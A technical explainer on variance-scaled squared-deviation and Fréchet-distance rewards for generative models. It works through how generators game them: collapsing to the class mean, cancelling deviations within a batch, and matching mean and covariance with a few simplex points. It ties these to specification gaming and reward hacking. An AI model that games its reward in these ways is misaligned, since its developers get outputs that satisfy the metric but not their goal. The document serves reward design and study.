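# Rewards that match class statistics: how variance-scaled squared-deviation objectives work and how generators game them

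## What the reward measures and what it stands in for

A variance-scaled squared-deviation reward trains a generative model by comparing its outputs with real examples on a few summary statistics. The penalty is the squared distance between the outputs' statistics and the average for the real examples, divided by the variance of the real examples. A developer might use this reward when the outputs should resemble a real population and no direct score for resemblance exists.

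The generator is the model being trained, and training adjusts it to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The reference population is the set of real examples that the outputs should resemble. Often these examples fall into classes, such as news reports and court judgments, and the developer asks the generator for an output of a particular class. A feature map turns each real example or generated output into a list of numbers, called its features. A feature can be simple, such as the number of words in a sentence, or hard to interpret, such as one coordinate of the vector that a neural network computes from an image. For each class, the developer calculates the mean and variance of every feature over the real examples. These are the class statistics, and the variance among examples of one class is called the within-class variance. Once the developer has the class statistics, the reward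 no longer requires the real examples.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the class is news reports, each output is one sentence, and the only feature is length in words. Suppose also that real news sentences average 20 words with a standard deviation of 8, so the variance is 64.

### The formula

Write $f_k(x)$ for feature number $k$ of an output $x$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ for the mean and variance of that feature in the class. The scaled squared deviation is

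$$D(x) = \sum_k \frac{(f_k(x) - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

The reward is $-D(x)$, so the best possible reward is zero.

Each term in the sum is a squared z-score, where the z-score is a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A 28-word news sentence has a z-score of 1 and a penalty of 1. A 36-word sentence has a z-score of 2 and a penalty of 4. A 4-word sentence has a z-score of −2 and the same penalty of 4, since squaring removes the sign. Squaring also makes the penalty grow faster farther from the mean. Going from 20 words to 28 adds 1, the next eight words add 3, and the eight after that add 5.

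The division matters once there is more than one feature. A second feature could be average word length, with an invented mean of 5 letters and standard deviation of 0.5. For a 28-word sentence whose words average 6 letters, the penalty without the division would be 64 + 1 = 65, nearly all of it from sentence length. With the division, it is 1 + 4 = 5, mostly from word length, the more unusual of the two measurements.

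This quantity is a special case of the squared Mahalanobis distance, $(f-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances, and the off-diagonal entries measure how each pair of features varies together. McLachlan explains in *Mahalanobis Distance* (1999) that the inverse matrix accounts for both differences in scale and correlations between features. If every off-diagonal entry is zero, only the scaling remains and the expression reduces to $D(x)$.

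The reward therefore has no term for correlation, which can make it a poor measure of how unusual a sentence is. Long sentences tend to have more commas. Suppose the correlation between length and comma count is 0.8, and two sentences are both one standard deviation longer than average. The first has a comma count one standard deviation above the mean, and the second is one standard deviation below it. The diagonal formula gives each sentence a penalty of 2. The full Mahalanobis formula gives about 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second, because a long sentence with few commas is much more unusual.

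### One formula, two rewards

A developer can apply the formula to each output separately and average the results over a batch of $n$ outputs. This gives a sample-level reward:

$$R_{\text{sample}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \frac{(f_k(x_i)-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Or the developer can average the features over the batch first and apply the formula once, to the averages. This gives a batch-level reward:

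$$R_{\text{batch}} = -\sum_k \frac{(\bar f_k-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \bar f_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i)$$

The sample-level and batch-level formulas differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the squaring. A loose description such as "penalise squared distance from the class mean" fits both, but their optima are different. The sample-level reward is highest only when every output equals the class mean, which is a form of collapse, while the batch-level reward is highest whenever the batch's average equals the class mean, however scattered the outputs. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in image generation between "sample-wise" rewards and rewards that depend on the whole set of images.

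Both uses have a long history in statistics. According to Orlov's encyclopedia article *Mahalanobis distance*, Mahalanobis introduced the measure as a distance between two normal distributions with different means and a common covariance matrix, which is the batch-level use. In McLachlan's simplest case, two groups with means 0 and 1 are one unit apart if each has variance 1, and two units apart if each has variance 1/4, because narrower groups overlap less. The documentation for the NAG library of numerical routines defines the distance both from a single point to a group and between two group means.

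Statisticians use the point-to-group distance to find outliers, which is quite safe because an outlier test flags only large distances and treats scores of 0.5 and 0.1 alike. A reward has no such threshold, so training continues to favour 0.1 over 0.5, and 0 over 0.1, even though the lower score does not make a sentence more typical of news writing in a way that a reader would care about.

A sample-level distance makes sense as a reward when the target is a single point, which a population of news sentences is not. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), an agent had to reach the state shown in a goal image, so the reward was meant to pull every attempt towards one point. One candidate reward was the negative Mahalanobis distance between the encoded current state and the encoded goal, though plain Euclidean distance worked better in practice.

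No published work seems to study exactly the class-mean reward, so claims about it rest on algebra and on experiments with related rewards. Two of those related rewards score text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) multiplies a quality reward by a style factor, which is the mean score over twelve features, including commas per hundred words and the mean and standard deviation of sentence length. For each feature, it divides the absolute deviation from a human value by the standard deviation across the human population. Unlike $D(x)$, it uses a human value specific to each item rather than to a class, gives full marks to any deviation within one standard deviation, and then lowers the score linearly to a floor at four standard deviations. Because every deviation within one standard deviation earns full marks, the style factor gives no incentive to move from typical to exactly average.

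*LexReward* (2026), a reward framework for legal language models, is closer to the news example. It takes reference statistics from 1,000 real Chinese court judgments, including the mean and standard deviation of sentence lengths. The reward for each of five style dimensions is the negative deviation from the reference divided by a fixed scale, and all five have equal weight. For conjunctions, the reference share of words is 0.0191 and the scale is about 0.0116.

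In these designs, the unit of output affects which kinds of variation the reward can measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* scores whole texts, so the spread of sentence lengths within a text can be a feature, and a text made of uniform 20-word sentences would score lower. Its style factor does not measure variation between texts.

### The Fréchet distance

The batch-level reward compares means and leaves out spread. The Fréchet distance includes both, and most of the relevant experiments use it. It fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the reference features and another to the generated ones, and compares the two fits:

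$$FD = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the reference features, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes this quantity as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the fitted Gaussians, which is the smallest average squared distance that points from one Gaussian must move to form the other.

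With one feature the formula becomes very simple. If the generated values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the trace term is $s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2s\sigma$, which is a perfect square, so

$$FD = (m-\mu)^2 + (s-\sigma)^2$$

Four small batches from the news example show how far the three measures can disagree. The first two score columns are penalties, the negatives of the rewards.

| Sentence lengths in the batch | Sample-level penalty | Batch-level penalty | Fréchet distance |
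|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 12, 12, 28, 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 28, 32 | 1.625 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 28, 28, 28, 28 | 1 | 1 | 128 |

The sample-level penalty and the Fréchet distance rank the top two batches in opposite order. The batch-level penalty is zero for three of the four.

This form of the Fréchet distance does not divide by variance, so its unit here is squared words. Dividing the feature by its reference standard deviation beforehand turns the distance into $(m-\mu)^2/\sigma^2 + (s/\sigma - 1)^2$, whose first term is the batch-level penalty. The same holds for the mean term with several features. The batch-level reward is therefore a Fréchet distance in standardised units without the spread term. Experiments on Fréchet distances apply to it only partly, because the spread term penalised generators in those experiments for losing variety and the batch-level reward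 does not.

The work behind these rewards begins with Mahalanobis, who first proposed his distance in 1930 to compare human groups and then published *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) brought feature matching to generative models in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. Feature matching instead trains the generator so that the discriminator's average features are the same for generated and real examples, using the squared distance between the means without dividing by variance. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, for evaluation. It applies the Fréchet distance to features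 from the Inception image network. *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features* (2019) returned to training, using feature means and variances computed in advance from a fixed network. Others tried the Fréchet distance as a training loss, but estimated it from single small batches. In 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues made training with this loss work at scale in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, and Li and colleagues used negative FID as a reinforcement-learning reward.

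### Proxies and gaming

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a developer optimises in place of the actual goal. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives the example of "minimize passenger discomfort", which nobody can measure directly, so designers have to find measurable stand-ins. "Resembles real news writing" is the same kind of goal, and the class statistics are its stand-in.

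In their case for FID, Heusel and colleagues explain that two distributions are equal only if they agree on the average of every function in a complete basis, which in general means infinitely many averages. They kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". The second batch in the table shows what these statistics can miss, even with a single feature. Half its sentences have 12 words and half have 28, so its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 8. That gives it a perfect Fréchet score, even though none of its sentences is close to the average length.

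The reward also omits everything outside the feature map. The word "budget" repeated twenty times has a length of 20 and earns the maximum sample-level reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator that compresses a rich goal into a few numbers must give the same score to many different behaviours, and that training can settle on whichever of them is easiest to produce. Adding features shrinks the set of equal-scoring behaviours but does not eliminate it.

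A proxy can diverge from its goal even when no generator is exploiting it. Lee and Kim examined a case where extra sampling steps in an image generator raised ImageReward, a score for individual images, while FID on the COCO photograph collection got worse. Two thirds of the worsening lay along one direction in feature space, which they associate with simple, single-subject compositions, but this can't be seen from FID alone.

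Class statistics are still useful for judging texts that nobody has optimised for length. Real news sentences have a typical length, and a large departure from it is some evidence that such a text is not news. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in a reference distribution does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds, rightly, that not every proxy turns harmful under optimisation. The outcome depends on the measure and on which behaviours the optimised system can produce.

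This kind of failure is usually called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

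Whether an output counts as gaming thus depends on what the developer wanted. Twenty repetitions of "budget" fail any sensible purpose. A generator that writes accurate, fluent news sentences of exactly 20 words each is a harder case. It may be adequate for a developer who needs one good sentence at a time, but it would fail for one building a synthetic news archive with natural variety. It would receive the maximum sample-level reward in both cases.

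## Scoring each output by its distance from the class average

Real news sentences earn a lower sample-level reward than text made only of 20-word sentences.

### How the reward penalises variety

Take one feature, and suppose the generator's outputs have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. An output's deviation from the class mean splits into its deviation from the generator's own mean and the gap between the two means: $f-\mu = (f-m)+(m-\mu)$. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, $2(f-m)(m-\mu)$, which averages to zero because the deviations $f-m$ do. The average of $(f-m)^2$ is $s^2$ by definition. Dividing by the class variance and summing over features gives the expected reward:

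$$E[R_{\text{sample}}] = -\sum_k \frac{(m_k-\mu_k)^2 + s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

A generator loses reward for having the wrong mean and for having any spread. The class variance appears only as a divisor, so the formula contains no target for the generator's variance, and a variance of zero scores best.

| Sentence lengths | Penalty for the mean | Penalty for the spread | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
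| Mean 36, standard deviation 8 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Mean 20, standard deviation 8 (real news) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Always 28 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean 20, standard deviation 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Text made only of 28-word sentences scores the same as real news, and text with any fixed sentence length from 13 to 27 words scores higher. If training starts from the top row, the rise from −5 to −1 can come from a real improvement, as the average length falls from 36 words to 20. Once the average is right, the reward rises further only because the sentences become more alike. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress throughout.

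With $d$ features, a perfect copy of the reference population loses 1 on each, so it scores $-d$, while a constant output at the class mean scores 0. This holds for any distribution shape and any correlation between features. Adding features makes the problem worse because each one adds its own penalty on spread. Extra rewards do not reliably protect variety in other settings either. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares an image model trained only on a reward for following the prompt with a version also trained on human-preference rewards. The second version had higher preference scores, but it drifted further from the original model and its images were no more diverse.

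The collapse is one case of a general result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the average of any per-output reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This happens even with better exploration or a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

Converging on a single output does little harm in tasks that need only one. Adaptive stress testing, for example, searches a simulation for likely ways a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) looks for collisions between a car and a pedestrian, using a reward that penalises each simulated action by its Mahalanobis distance from the expected action. The search therefore favours failures made up of ordinary behaviour, and one such failure is useful even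 if the search finds no others.

In the news example, every 20-word sentence scores 0, so the optimum allows endless different sentences of that length. Training can still narrow them down, according to Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their analysis, the update to an outcome is its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one therefore gets the larger update. They tested this on a grid with four equally good regions, using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that compares each output's reward with those of others in its group. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which seems too strong,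 since every advantage shrinks towards zero as the good outcomes take up most of the probability.

### Why the mean can be unlike the class

When sentence length is the only feature scored, the outputs lack variety, but each is still typical of the class, since plenty of real sentences have about 20 words. As the number of features grows, an output close to the average on all of them is no longer typical.

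The squared z-score of a Gaussian feature has mean 1 and variance 2. For $d$ independent Gaussian features, the scaled squared deviation $D$ of a real example therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relies on the same fact for the full Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlated features. With 100 features, real examples have an average $D$ of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. More than 99% lie between 64 and 144, and only about seven in a million fall below 50, but the reward is highest at a $D$ of 0.

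Being average on every feature at once is rare. In a Gaussian population, about 38% of members lie within half a standard deviation of the mean on any one feature, but if ten features are independent, only about 7 in 100,000 do so on all ten. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) describes a US Air Force study in which Gilbert Daniels took ten body measurements of 4,063 men. He found nobody who was close to average on all ten, even though body measurements are correlated, which should make such a man easier to find.

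A Gaussian's probability density is highest at its mean, yet in many dimensions its samples rarely fall close to the mean. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region close to the mean has very little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never look like it.

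Vowels argues that when there are many variables, a point too close to the mean should also count as an outlier. By that standard, the output that scores best under this reward is an extreme outlier, but a test that flags only large distances would miss it.

When a class has two clusters, this score can favor outputs unlike any real example, even with only one feature. Suppose half the sentences in a class are photo captions of exactly 12 words and half are body text of exactly 28. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 8, so every real sentence scores −1, while a 20-word sentence, which never occurs in the class, scores higher, at 0.

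When clusters are unequal in size, sentences in the smaller one get a larger penalty, even though they are just as genuine. If captions make up 90% of the class, the mean is 13.6 and the variance about 23. A caption then has a penalty of 0.11, and a body sentence has a penalty of 9, which is 81 times larger.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Developers usually supplement the reward with a term that discourages collapse. We can calculate this term's effect exactly for one Gaussian feature. Let $z$ be the feature's z-score, so that the reward is $-z^2$, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the added term.

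One option is to add an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$, which rewards the generator for producing varied outputs. The best distribution is then proportional to $\exp(-z^2/\beta)$, a bell curve with variance $\beta/2$, or $\beta\sigma^2/2$ in the original units. The generator has half the variance of the class when $\beta = 1$, the same variance when $\beta = 2$, and twice the variance when $\beta = 4$. The matching weight is 2 because the logarithm of the Gaussian density is $-z^2/2$ plus a constant, and the reward, $-z^2$, is twice the part that depends on $z$. Doubling the reward would require doubling $\beta$ too.

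This result assumes that the bonus applies to the entropy of the feature. In practice it usually applies to the entropy of whole outputs, and there are far more long sentences than short ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 times as many 21-word strings as 20-word strings. If any string of words can be an output, then at $\beta = 2$ the best generator writes random strings whose lengths average about 609 words and still have a standard deviation of exactly 8.

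The more common choice is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the generator's distribution has moved from that of a base model, normally the model as it was before this training. Korbak and colleagues give the optimum as

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $r$ is the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each output. The log-probability of an output then equals its log-probability under the base model, plus $r/\beta$, plus a constant. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the same expression for image generators.

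Suppose the base model already matches the class perfectly. The optimum is then proportional to $\exp(-z^2/2)\exp(-z^2/\beta)$, which has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\beta}{\beta+2}$$

At $\beta = 2$, an entropy bonus recovers the class distribution, but a KL penalty leaves only half the variance. The KL penalty gives a distribution proportional to the product of the original model's density and the exponentiated reward, and both factors favour values near the mean. Even a model that already matches the class is therefore narrowed at any finite $\beta$.

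A large weight $\beta$ limits the loss of variance but also limits how much the reward can correct. If the base model has the right spread and the wrong mean, the optimum keeps a fraction $\beta/(\beta+2)$ of both the error in the mean and the variance. For example, if the class average is 20 words, a base model that averages 28 words with a standard deviation of 8 would, at $\beta = 2$, end up averaging 24 words with a standard deviation of 5.7.

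| KL weight $\beta$ | Variance kept | Standard deviation of sentence length | Error in the mean corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.7 words | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.7 words | 50% |
| 18 | 90% | 7.6 words | 10% |
| 198 | 99% | 8.0 words | 1% |

Work on other rewards describes a similar trade-off. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. *ReNFT* (2026) observes that such a penalty can restore lost variety in an image model but makes the attainable reward depend on the base model.

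The effect of halving each feature's variance adds up across features. With 100 independent features and $\beta = 2$, the generator's outputs have an average $D$ of 50. About half of them are so close to the class mean that at most seven in a million real examples are closer.

When two clusters are unequal in size, the smaller one is suppressed even more strongly. In the class with 90% captions, a perfect base model would write body sentences 10% of the time, and training with $\beta = 2$ would reduce that to about 0.13%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in general, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the same exponential weighting to help explain diversity loss in image generators.

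The KL penalty has one clear advantage over an entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues note that two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. So "budget" repeated twenty times would be as rare among the trained generator's 20-word sentences as among the base model's.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the base model gives every output some probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too, which rules out total collapse. This is consistent with the variance formula, which gives a positive value for any positive $\beta$. But the guarantee still allows a large loss of variance, since a generator with 5% of the original variance also satisfies it.

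The guarantee also assumes a fixed reward, but GRPO rescales the reward during training by dividing each output's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. As outputs become more alike, so do their rewards, and the division magnifies the small differences that remain. For one Gaussian feature, a perfect base model and large groups, the variance settles at $1-\sqrt{2}/\beta$ of the class variance. At $\beta = 2$ that is 29%, compared with 50% under a fixed reward. If $\beta$ is below about 1.4, the variance shrinks towards zero despite the penalty.

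### Diversity loss measured in image generators

Those results are derived algebraically. The closest experiments used image generators trained on other sample-level rewards, mostly neural networks that predict which image people will prefer. These rewards contain no class mean, so the experiments can show whether scoring outputs one at a time reduces variety, but not whether a generator converges on the class average.

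In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the image model FLUX before and after training on one such reward, HPS-v2.1. They wrote 3,200 prompts for specific faces, art styles, layouts and tones, 800 for each category, and measured how much the resulting images varied. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are versions of GRPO for image generators, SRPO is another training method, and D²-Align is the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

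| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

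The two methods that raised the reward most also lost variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the style coverage and 59% of the tonal spread. Tonal spread is the measure closest to the algebra above, because it adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images. When 20 evaluators chose which of the five models best showed the requested variety of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7%.

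SRPO mostly avoided the collapse, and its outputs were more varied than FLUX's on three measures. But it trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the two GRPO methods, and ended with a lower HPS-v2.1 score than FLUX had at the start, so it may simply have optimised the reward less. D²-Align is a better counterexample because it raised the score and kept the variety. It did so by changing the reward to offset HPS-v2.1's tendency to favour smooth, glossy images. A learned reward may have a bias that developers can correct in this way, whereas the preference for uniform outputs is part of the class-mean reward's formula.

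Chen and colleagues also trained with a second reward, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. Flow-GRPO then lost less variety, with a style coverage of 0.133 and a tonal spread of 0.316, and its faces were about as varied as the original model's. Its HPS-v2.1 score also rose less, to 0.343.

The prompts in that study explicitly ask for variety. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a generator produces different images from the same caption. They explain collapse by treating the outputs as a mixture of visual types, such as different compositions or styles. A type whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common, and the others decline until only the highest-scoring type is left.

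Their method clusters the images made from one caption by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of its cluster. With 16 images, one alone in its cluster would get a bonus of 4, and each image in a cluster of 9 would get 1.33.

Liu and colleagues also changed the penalty for moving away from the base model. This kind of image generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, and the KL penalty at each step is a squared distance between two means divided by a variance. The variance is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest there, even though the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Liu and colleagues removed the division by variance for the first four steps and dropped the penalty after that.

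They compared their method with Flow-GRPO, run without a KL penalty because the penalty slowed the improvement in quality. On the image model SD3.5-M with the preference reward PickScore, the diversity score was 0.128 for Flow-GRPO and 0.152 for their method, a gain of 19%. The PickScores were nearly equal, at 0.881 and 0.884. In two other combinations of model and reward, diversity rose by about 14%. The comparison doesn't include diversity scores for the models before training, so it doesn't show how much diversity Flow-GRPO had lost.

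The clustering bonus works because an image's reward depends on the other images the generator produced. Li and colleagues' distribution-wise reward goes further and scores the statistics of a whole set of images.

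## Scoring the average of a batch

The batch-level reward is the simplest reward for a set of outputs. Unlike the sample-level reward, it gives its best score to a generator that perfectly copies the reference population, provided the batch is large. But many other generators get the same score.

In a large batch, the average of feature $k$ settles at the generator's own mean $m_k$, so the penalty is

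$$\sum_k \frac{(m_k-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

This is zero if and only if every mean is right. The formula depends on nothing else about the generator, so any distribution with the right means scores perfectly, whatever its spread or shape.

In the news example, a batch of sentences that alternate between 1 word and 39 words averages 20 words, so its penalty is zero. A batch of nine 10-word sentences and one 110-word sentence also averages 20 and has a penalty of zero. Errors of opposite sign cancel because the batch-level reward averages before it squares. The sample-level reward squares each deviation before averaging, so it gives these two batches penalties of 5.6 and 14.1, compared with 1 for real news.

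A batch can get a perfect score however bad one of its outputs is, because the other outputs can always offset it. For example, ninety-nine 10-word sentences and one 1,010-word sentence match a target average of 20 words. With several features, deviations cancel separately for each one, so a batch can have the right average length and the right average number of commas even if all the commas are in the shortest sentences.

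Generators can have the right mean and the wrong spread even without such a reward. Lee and Kim compared protein structures generated by La-Proteina with real proteins. The means were almost equal along two of the three directions in feature space that contributed most to the Fréchet distance, but the generated structures had only 5% and 16% of the real variance along those two. A penalty on the mean along those directions would be close to zero.

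Language models also tend to vary too little. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, counted 67 linguistic features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from verbs, in texts by people and seven open models. In four of the five kinds of text, including BBC news, the models' writing tended to have less total variance than the human writing. Some averages also differed from the human ones, and the models used longer words in every kind of text. A batch-level reward on these features would favour correcting the averages but give no credit for restoring the variety.

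### Adding the variance

A developer can add the spread term from the Fréchet distance, which is $(s/\sigma-1)^2$ for one standardised feature. The batches below all average 20 words in length, so this term is their whole penalty.

| Sentence lengths in the batch | Standard deviation | Penalty with the spread term |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 10 words, one of 110 | 30 | 7.56 |
| Half of 1 word, half of 39 | 19 | 1.89 |
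| All of 20 words | 0 | 1 |
| Half of 12 words, half of 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Four of 16 words, one of 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Sixty-four of 19 words, one of 84 | 8 | 0 |

The new term penalises the two most spread-out batches and the constant one. It also limits how extreme an output can be in a batch that scores perfectly. An output that makes up a fraction $p$ of the batch can be at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, because a larger distance would by itself make the variance too high. A sentence that makes up a tenth of the batch can therefore have at most 44 words, not 110.

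The last three batches match the mean and standard deviation exactly. If real lengths roughly follow a bell curve, about 65% of real sentences have between 13 and 27 words, but the batch of 12-word and 28-word sentences has none in that range.

The final batch is worse because it has nearly collapsed. Of its 65 sentences, 64 have 19 words, and the one 84-word sentence supplies almost all the variance. A variance term therefore rules out a generator that always produces sentences of the same length, but not one that does so 98% of the time.

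Adding more features doesn't help if the reward checks only their means and variances. Suppose a generator alternates between two texts, one with every feature a standard deviation above its mean and the other with every feature a standard deviation below. The batch matches every mean and variance, however many features there are. But the features are perfectly correlated, so a developer could detect this by checking the covariance.

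### Adding the covariance

Covariance matters to anyone studying relationships between variables in generated data. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) compares two generators on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, had a better FID score than a simple Gaussian baseline (72 versus 192, where lower is better). Yet regressions produced coefficients with the wrong sign on the autoencoder's data but not on the Gaussian's. FID does compare covariances, but only those of Inception features, so a good score doesn't guarantee the right relationships between other variables.

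Even when the reward covers the full covariance matrix of the relevant features, a generator can match it with only a few distinct outputs. For $d$ features, $d+1$ equally common feature vectors can match any mean and any full-rank covariance matrix (full-rank means that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others).

With two features, the construction is an equilateral triangle. First whiten the features, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. Then place three points at

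$$\left(\sqrt2,\,0\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt6}{2}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt6}{2}\right)$$

Each coordinate averages 0. The squared first coordinates are 2, ½ and ½, and the squared second coordinates are 0, 1½ and 1½, so both sets average 1. The products of the two coordinates add up to 0, so the coordinates are uncorrelated.

Suppose sentence length and average word length are uncorrelated, with the means and standard deviations from the earlier example. The three points are then sentences of about 31 words averaging 5 letters, about 14 words averaging 5.6 letters, and about 14 words averaging 4.4 letters. A generator that repeats these three sentences forever matches both means, both variances and the correlation, apart from rounding.

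In higher dimensions, the triangle becomes a regular simplex, a set of $d+1$ points that are all equally far apart. Xiu (2007), in *Numerical integration formulas of degree two*, gives coordinates for it. For point $k$, numbered from 0 to $d$, the coordinates come in pairs:

$$v_{k,2r-1}=\sqrt2\cos\frac{2rk\pi}{d+1},\qquad v_{k,2r}=\sqrt2\sin\frac{2rk\pi}{d+1}$$

Here $r$ runs from 1 to $d/2$, rounded down, and if $d$ is odd, the last coordinate is $(-1)^k$. Finally, undoing the whitening with $x_k = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}v_k$ gives the points mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

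At least $d+1$ points are needed. Fewer points always lie in a space of fewer than $d$ dimensions, as Julier and Uhlmann explain in *Reduced Sigma Point Filters for the Propagation of Means and Covariances*, so their covariance matrix cannot have full rank. With exactly $d+1$ equally weighted points, the simplex is the only solution in whitened coordinates, apart from rotations and reflections, by a theorem that Abramson and Goldstein prove in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices*. Julier and Uhlmann wanted small sets of points for tracking vehicles, where using a few points to represent a whole distribution saves computation. When a generator produces only a few points in place of a whole distribution, that is a form of collapse.

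FID uses 2,048 Inception features, so 2,049 feature vectors are enough to match the mean and covariance. Developers often calculate FID from about 50,000 images, and a set of about that size, with 24 copies each of 2,049 images, could therefore have an FID of zero.

The individual outputs would not look unusual either, because each has a squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of exactly $d$, the average for Gaussian samples. A test that flags outputs for being too far from the mean or too close to it would miss them. The squared distances would look suspicious as a group, though, because those of real Gaussian samples would vary around 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64.

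In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tested a less extreme case, using 2,500 feature vectors arranged in two clusters and adjusted to match the mean and covariance of a sample of real image features. Their FID against that sample was 0.003. A second sample of real features scored much worse, at 19.5, because its mean and covariance differed slightly by chance.

Chen also proves that any distribution whose covariance is not zero shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution. Some of these alternatives are fairly harmless. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) shows that the Fréchet distance is zero between a standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$ in every dimension. For news, the uniform distribution would spread sentence lengths evenly from about 6 to 34 words, and few readers would notice.

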